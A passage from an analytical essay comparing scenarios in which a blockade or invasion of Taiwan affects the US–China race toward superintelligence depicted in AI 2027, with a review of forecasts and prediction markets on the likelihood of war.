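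Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily hardened race would cause panic. In AI 2027 both countries harden their projects, but neither promises not to attack the other's, so the scenario doesn't test Mazarr's proposal. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country can dominate. In AI 2027, however, OpenBrain's research goes from three to fifty times normal speed in eight months. At that pace, China would have to accept losing if it promised not to attack, and better protection for OpenBrain would only make China's position more hopeless.

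Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments can monitor both more easily than improvements in algorithms, and sabotage could then prevent a dangerous project from starting, but everyone would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. In AI 2027, this would mean stopping the CDZ and OpenBrain's largest data centers in 2026, when Chinese leaders are only beginning to take AI seriously and few people in Washington have heard of superintelligence.

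## Alternative stories in which war over Taiwan comes sooner, later or for other reasons

Several writers have described a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which AI 2027 leaves out. They disagree about when it comes, who provokes it and whether AI has anything to do with it.

### An invasion in late 2026

Yitz posted *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* on the forum LessWrong a few days after AI 2027 came out. The story accepts most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. In 2025 a trade war leads to a depression. By early 2026 the United States gets few Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain reuses the ones it already has. China's chips are mostly old or smuggled, so it can't keep up even with OpenBrain's slow growth. China had always planned to invade Taiwan and now does so a year or two early. The United States stays out, partly because it no longer buys much from the island.

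After TSMC's engineers wreck their factory, the US and China rush to build replacements, which will take more than four years. The American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself, to leave some for other industries, while China gives DeepCent everything it can. In 2027 DeepCent builds an AI slightly better than its best human researcher, but the AI only triples the speed of research. By December progress has almost stopped, and activists hope for a treaty before the new factories open.

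The easy Chinese victory is more plausible than it may seem, because American forces don't fight in this story, as they did in the CSIS wargames where China usually lost. The weakest step is the halt in AI progress. Losing 80% of new chips from December 2026 would leave the United States about 44% short of compute a year later, which would slow research but not stop it. Yitz bases the halt on another assumption, that thousands of copies of one AI think too much alike to have many new ideas and are worth only about ten very fast colleagues. The commenter mishka calls this very questionable and an important crux. It is also a technical assumption, although Yitz describes the differences from AI 2027 as primarily political. If AI copies can work on different ideas, as they do in AI 2027, an intelligence explosion could still happen after the loss of Taiwan.

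Kokotajlo called the outcome plausible and thought the story was the best of the few that readers had sent him. His main complaint was that it ended too soon, since he wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029. New factories open around 2031, so the invasion postpones the race and leaves open how it ends. China had not invaded by the end of November 2026, so the story's date has nearly passed.

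### A blockade in 2028 that ends in a settlement

In July 2025, Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, tried to imagine how China could gain control of Taiwan without a disaster. In his scenario, the Chinese navy surrounds the island in April 2028 and threatens to seize or sink any departing ship that refuses inspection. Aircraft leaving Taiwan have to land on the mainland first, and China threatens to bomb the runways of any airport that lets a plane evade this rule. Taiwan complies, and the United States responds only with sanctions. Taiwan's trade falls by about 5% and air travel by 20%.

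China then offers to relax the blockade if Taiwan gradually accepts Chinese sovereignty, and threatens to tighten it if Taiwan refuses. After six months they reach an agreement. Taiwan recognizes Beijing as its legitimate ruler and gives it an immediate veto over new laws, but otherwise governs itself for ten more years. After that, China takes more control, roughly as it did in Hong Kong.

McCluskey gives a negotiated agreement without casualties a 25% chance and says his scenario is probably too optimistic. He doesn't say whether the 25% assumes that a blockade has begun. If it does, the chance that events will follow his scenario from the start is below 25%.

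Taiwan's surrender is the hardest step to believe. A democracy would be giving up its independence after losing 5% of its trade, almost entirely out of fear of something worse. McCluskey thinks Taiwan has little choice, and points to drone production as one sign of its weakness. According to figures he got from an AI search tool, China makes more than six million drones a year and Taiwan at most 10,000. A reader replied that most of these are small drones like those used near the front line in Ukraine. A battle across the Taiwan Strait would need large, long-range ones, which even Ukraine makes only in the tens of thousands.

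Taiwan might also have stronger countermoves than these stories allow. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons program until the late 1980s and now makes cruise missiles that could reach targets such as the Three Gorges Dam. Other commenters think that a new nuclear program would make war very likely, and that conventional missiles couldn't break such a massive dam at an acceptable cost. A small island would also struggle to protect nuclear weapons from a first strike. Taiwan's position may therefore be as weak as McCluskey thinks, but its voters might still reject his terms.

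The blockade hardly affects the AI race at first. China avoids seizing chips that American rules forbid it to buy, although it hints that this restraint won't last. McCluskey says he is confused about who would end up with Taiwan's chips. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that China could use a blockade to bargain for better access to them. Washington might loosen its export controls as part of a settlement, or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. An American government that didn't expect superintelligence might consider this a small concession for peace. China would then gain more in the AI race from a peaceful settlement than from a war that destroyed the factories.

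### A blockade in 2034, after American sabotage

In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), by Romeo Dean of the AI 2027 team (posting as romeo), AI automates coding in early 2033, and the story then splits into two branches. In the fast branch, an American company builds superintelligence within months and Taiwan plays no part. The blockade happens only in the slow branch, where China has time to overtake the United States.

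China does this through manufacturing. Between 2031 and early 2034, robots help it increase its production of AI chips eightfold, while Western production grows fourfold. Chinese AI companies pay about $500 for the equivalent of an Nvidia H100, and American companies pay $2,500. Late in 2034, the US government thinks it is about to lose the race and stops worrying much about whether China detects its sabotage. China finds the hidden access that American hackers have left in its data centers, blockades Taiwan, and uses its spies to sabotage American AI in return.

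China builds a superintelligence in June 2035, despite American attacks on its data centers with smuggled drones and robots. The superintelligence directs nearly a billion robots in a rapid military buildup. The United States threatens missile strikes, but China's new air defenses can stop even intercontinental missiles, and Washington surrenders.

The blockade contributes little to this result. By 2034 the United States has moved so much chip production home that a blockade cuts its supply of new chips by only 40%. If American compute is growing as fast as Western chip production, at 1.6x a year, a six-month blockade leaves the country with about 8% less compute than it would otherwise have had. A government that was already winning would be risking war for a small gain, though it might still want to punish the sabotage.

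The weakest step is the American surrender. It requires China's air defenses to become almost perfect within about six months, and the United States to do nothing with its nuclear weapons even though it can see that they will soon be useless. Powell's argument about first strikes suggests that this would be an extremely dangerous period. Dean wrote the story in three days and calls its endings weak. He has also become less confident that China would master chip-printing machines as quickly as it does in the story, and now puts that pace at about the 30th percentile of his expectations instead of the 50th.

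Dean worked on both AI 2027 and this later story, in which the losing country behaves as the theory of preventive war predicts. The United States sabotages its rival, attacks data centers on Chinese soil and threatens to bomb more. China, the losing country in AI 2027, tries nothing so forceful. Its poor chances of success explain part of the difference, but America's chances in 2035 turn out to be no better.

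### Wars that have nothing to do with AI

*Taiwan war timelines* objects to Dean's story because the blockade comes so late and only in response to attacks on Chinese AI. The post argues that China may well attack before either government takes superintelligence seriously, for reasons it had long before the AI race. China is building barges for landing troops and practicing landings with civilian ferries. Its leaders may also think they have only a few years before slower growth and an aging population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the post was written, might want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

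Other analysts list triggers that are also unrelated to AI. Asia Society's *The Stakes* expects an invasion to follow either Taiwan formally declaring independence or Xi deciding that peaceful unification has become impossible. Chanu and Clark (2025), in *The 2027 PLA Centenary Celebration*, add a political crisis that weakens Xi's hold on the Party, a pro-independence campaign in Taiwan's 2028 election, and Taiwan joining AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. They think an invasion in 2027 is unlikely but a quarantine followed by a blockade is likely, and they expect the Trump administration to respond without force unless China invades.

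*Taiwan war timelines* concedes that it was reasonable to ignore a war over Taiwan when many people expected AI to take off around 2027, because that left little time for one. Later forecasts leave more time. A newer model from the AI Futures Project, using Lifland's estimates, puts fully automated coding in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. The post therefore asks AI forecasters to say whether they are leaving out a war and, if so, how likely they think one is. It also calls for separate forecasts of AI progress during a war.

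Kokotajlo replied that it was misleading to conclude from the model that the team now expected takeoff in the 2030s. The post now attributes such dates only to some of AI 2027's forecasters, and a footnote advises anyone confident that the world will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 to give the post's argument less weight. That concession is sensible, but it applies only to people who are very confident. Another commenter calculated from Kokotajlo's published forecasts that he gave automated coding at most a 27% chance by January 2028. At the time, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave an invasion of Taiwan a 22% chance by the end of 2027. By those estimates, an invasion before 2028 was nearly as likely as automated coding, the breakthrough that AI 2027 is about.

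The post also claims, not quite fairly, that AI 2027's China considers attacking Taiwan only because of the American lead in compute. In the slowdown ending, China was preparing to invade "anyway". The scenario allows for an older quarrel over Taiwan, but no war starts because of it.

Mitchell Porter's *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, imagines the wars over Ukraine and Iran joined by one over Taiwan, with Russia, China and Iran on the same side. American forces are stretched across several regions, and the Pentagon has already moved missile defenses from South Korea to the Persian Gulf. A long war with Iran would give China an opportunity to move against Taiwan. An American victory could also give it a reason to, because Washington would have more control over the oil China buys.

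Porter considers several possibilities. In one, China takes Taiwan, uses economic warfare to burst America's AI bubble, and leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. The last step is the weakest, because China would also lose Taiwanese chips and a lot of trade. The first step has looked less likely since he wrote, because the two governments have opened talks on AI even though the war with Iran delayed a Trump–Xi summit. Porter also considers a peaceful division of the world into spheres of influence, though he doubts that the United States would hand over an island so important to AI.

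### What it means for China's military to be ready by 2027

Many predictions of an attack in 2027 come from a target that Xi has reportedly set for the PLA. In 2021 Admiral Phil Davidson, then the American commander in the region, warned that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. Fox News notes that people in Washington came to call this period the "Davidson Window". In 2023 CIA director William Burns said American intelligence knew that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. Burns immediately added that this didn't mean an attack would come in 2027, as ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, points out.

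In late 2025 the Pentagon reported that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. But in March 2026 American intelligence agencies reported that China didn't currently plan to invade in 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agencies also found that China had no fixed timetable for unification and that its officials saw a landing as very difficult and likely to fail.

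The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) describes the intelligence report as an apparent retreat from the Pentagon's view. It notes that the public version gave no reasons and came out while Trump was taking a softer line toward China. Politics may have affected the tone, but the two assessments are compatible, because the Pentagon was describing what China wants to be able to do and the intelligence agencies were describing what it plans to do.

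It is also unclear whether the PLA will meet the target. In January 2026 the Party accused its highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, of serious violations of discipline. ICDS thinks that the turmoil in the army and recent changes in Taiwan's politics make a war unlikely in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps in 2029 too. Porter mentions the opposite interpretation, that Xi is removing generals who weren't committed to the goal. Both could be true, since a purge can make an army more obedient and less competent.

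The target matters for AI 2027 because the PLA would be ready in the same year that AI gives Beijing a new reason to fight. The reassuring intelligence report is weak evidence about that situation, because it describes Chinese plans as of early 2026. An article in Lawfare suggests that faster progress in American labs, together with continued chip controls and tougher talk from Washington, could make Chinese leaders reconsider how near human-level AI is. They might then look for ways to slow American AI, and the PLA would already have invasion plans it had prepared for other reasons.

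### How likely forecasters think a war is

Forecasts differ partly because they define an attack differently. Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* counts an offensive to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs, including small islands near the Chinese coast. Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* requires a large, sustained operation and excludes blockades. Manifold's *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?* excludes limited fighting that doesn't lead to a major war.

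The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on invasions and blockades. Its page *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) also displays the blockade forecast. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) covers a smaller incident, asking whether Taiwan will accuse China of landing soldiers on the Pratas Islands, a remote group that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea.

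| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale invasion | End of 2026 | 7% | Manifold, May 2026 |
| Reported Chinese landing on the Pratas Islands | End of 2026 | 23% | Good Judgment Open, March 2026 |
| Attack intended as an invasion | End of 2027 | 20% | Manifold, July 2025 |
| Offensive to take any inhabited territory | End of 2027 | About 18% | Polymarket, May 2026 |
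| Full-scale invasion | 2028 | 15% | casens on Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Invasion | Before 2030 | 37% | Manifold, quoted in *Taiwan war timelines* |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | casens on Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | casens on Metaculus, November 2025 |

The estimates for 2027 are close together, but some come from small groups. About 90 people contributed to the blockade forecast, compared with more than 850 for the invasion forecast on the same site. *Taiwan war timelines* says 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 may be a little high, and its author has bet accordingly.

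Surveys of specialists also suggest that China is more likely to use limited force than to invade. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed a decade of forecasts. In a 2022 CSIS survey of 64 China experts, 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would use force short of an invasion within ten years, and only 8% said this of an invasion. These figures are shares of experts, so they can't be compared directly with the markets' probabilities. In a larger 2023 survey of international relations scholars, the median estimate was a 10–19% chance that China would use force within a year.

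Confident predictions of when a war over Taiwan would start have a poor record. Von Sydow recounts that the former national security adviser Robert O'Brien warned in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years, and gave the same warning in 2023. An American general wrote in a leaked memo that he had a gut feeling the United States would be at war with China in 2025.

If the risk is spread evenly over time, the forecasters' 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 means about 23% by the end of 2027, and less than 5% between mid-August and December 2027, when the crisis in AI 2027 is at its worst. AI 2027 was written as a most likely course of events, so it was fair to leave out a blockade for the older reasons. That omission would be hard to defend in a story that runs to 2035, by which time these forecasters think a blockade is more likely than not. Dean's 2034 blockade is therefore unremarkable,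 but forecasters might expect a different cause and an earlier date.

### Whether a war would slow AI or remove caution

The stories differ most in what a war does to AI. The table also includes Krym's simulation of a 2026 invasion.

| Story | First move | What the dispute is about | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | China invades in late 2026 | Chips and an old claim to Taiwan | Progress stalls until new factories open |
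| *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* | China invades in March or November 2026 | AI, or American weakness | The American lead shrinks and neither side can slow down |
| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | China acts while other wars distract the US | Taiwan and American power | America's AI boom may collapse |
| Bayesian Investor | China blockades in April 2028 | Sovereignty | Little, unless the settlement gives China more chips |
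| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | US sabotage, then a Chinese blockade in late 2034 | The lead in AI | Both sides slow down, then China wins |

According to *Taiwan war timelines*, a conflict would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting the supply of chips. Krym, replying to Yitz, doubts that the delay would make anyone safer. With Taiwan destroyed, OpenBrain and DeepCent might both reach similarly misaligned AI by 2030, with neither far enough ahead to have time for safety work. If only one of them slowed down, it could end up with a trustworthy AI that was weaker than its rival's dangerous one. Krym sees few ways this could end safely: the AIs turn out to be harmless, both sides slow down together, or the weaker, trustworthy AI restrains the stronger one.

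This argument depends on the two sides having about the same amount of compute, which is less likely than Krym's simulation suggests. But a lead helps safety only if a government is willing to use it for safety work, and a government at war probably wouldn't be. *Taiwan war timelines* considers what would happen if leaders realized AI's importance during a war. It predicts secret crash programs, attacks on chip factories and data centers, assassinations, and little room for safety research or cooperation. It adds that heavy sabotage by both sides could delay advanced AI significantly.

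The cause of the war therefore matters as much as its date. If China attacked over sovereignty while neither government cared much about superintelligence, Chinese chip factories might survive, because Washington would have less reason to bomb them. American AI companies would lose their main chip supplier, but neither government would necessarily start a crash AI program. In a war over AI, both governments would have strong reason to develop it quickly with whatever chips they had left.

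Yitz hopes that the delay will be long enough for a treaty. The destruction of TSMC would make the limits on chip production that Abecassis favors easier to enforce, because future growth in compute would depend on a few huge factories that take years to build and are hard to hide. But agreeing on a treaty would be much harder politically. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but neither country had just conquered one of the other's partners.
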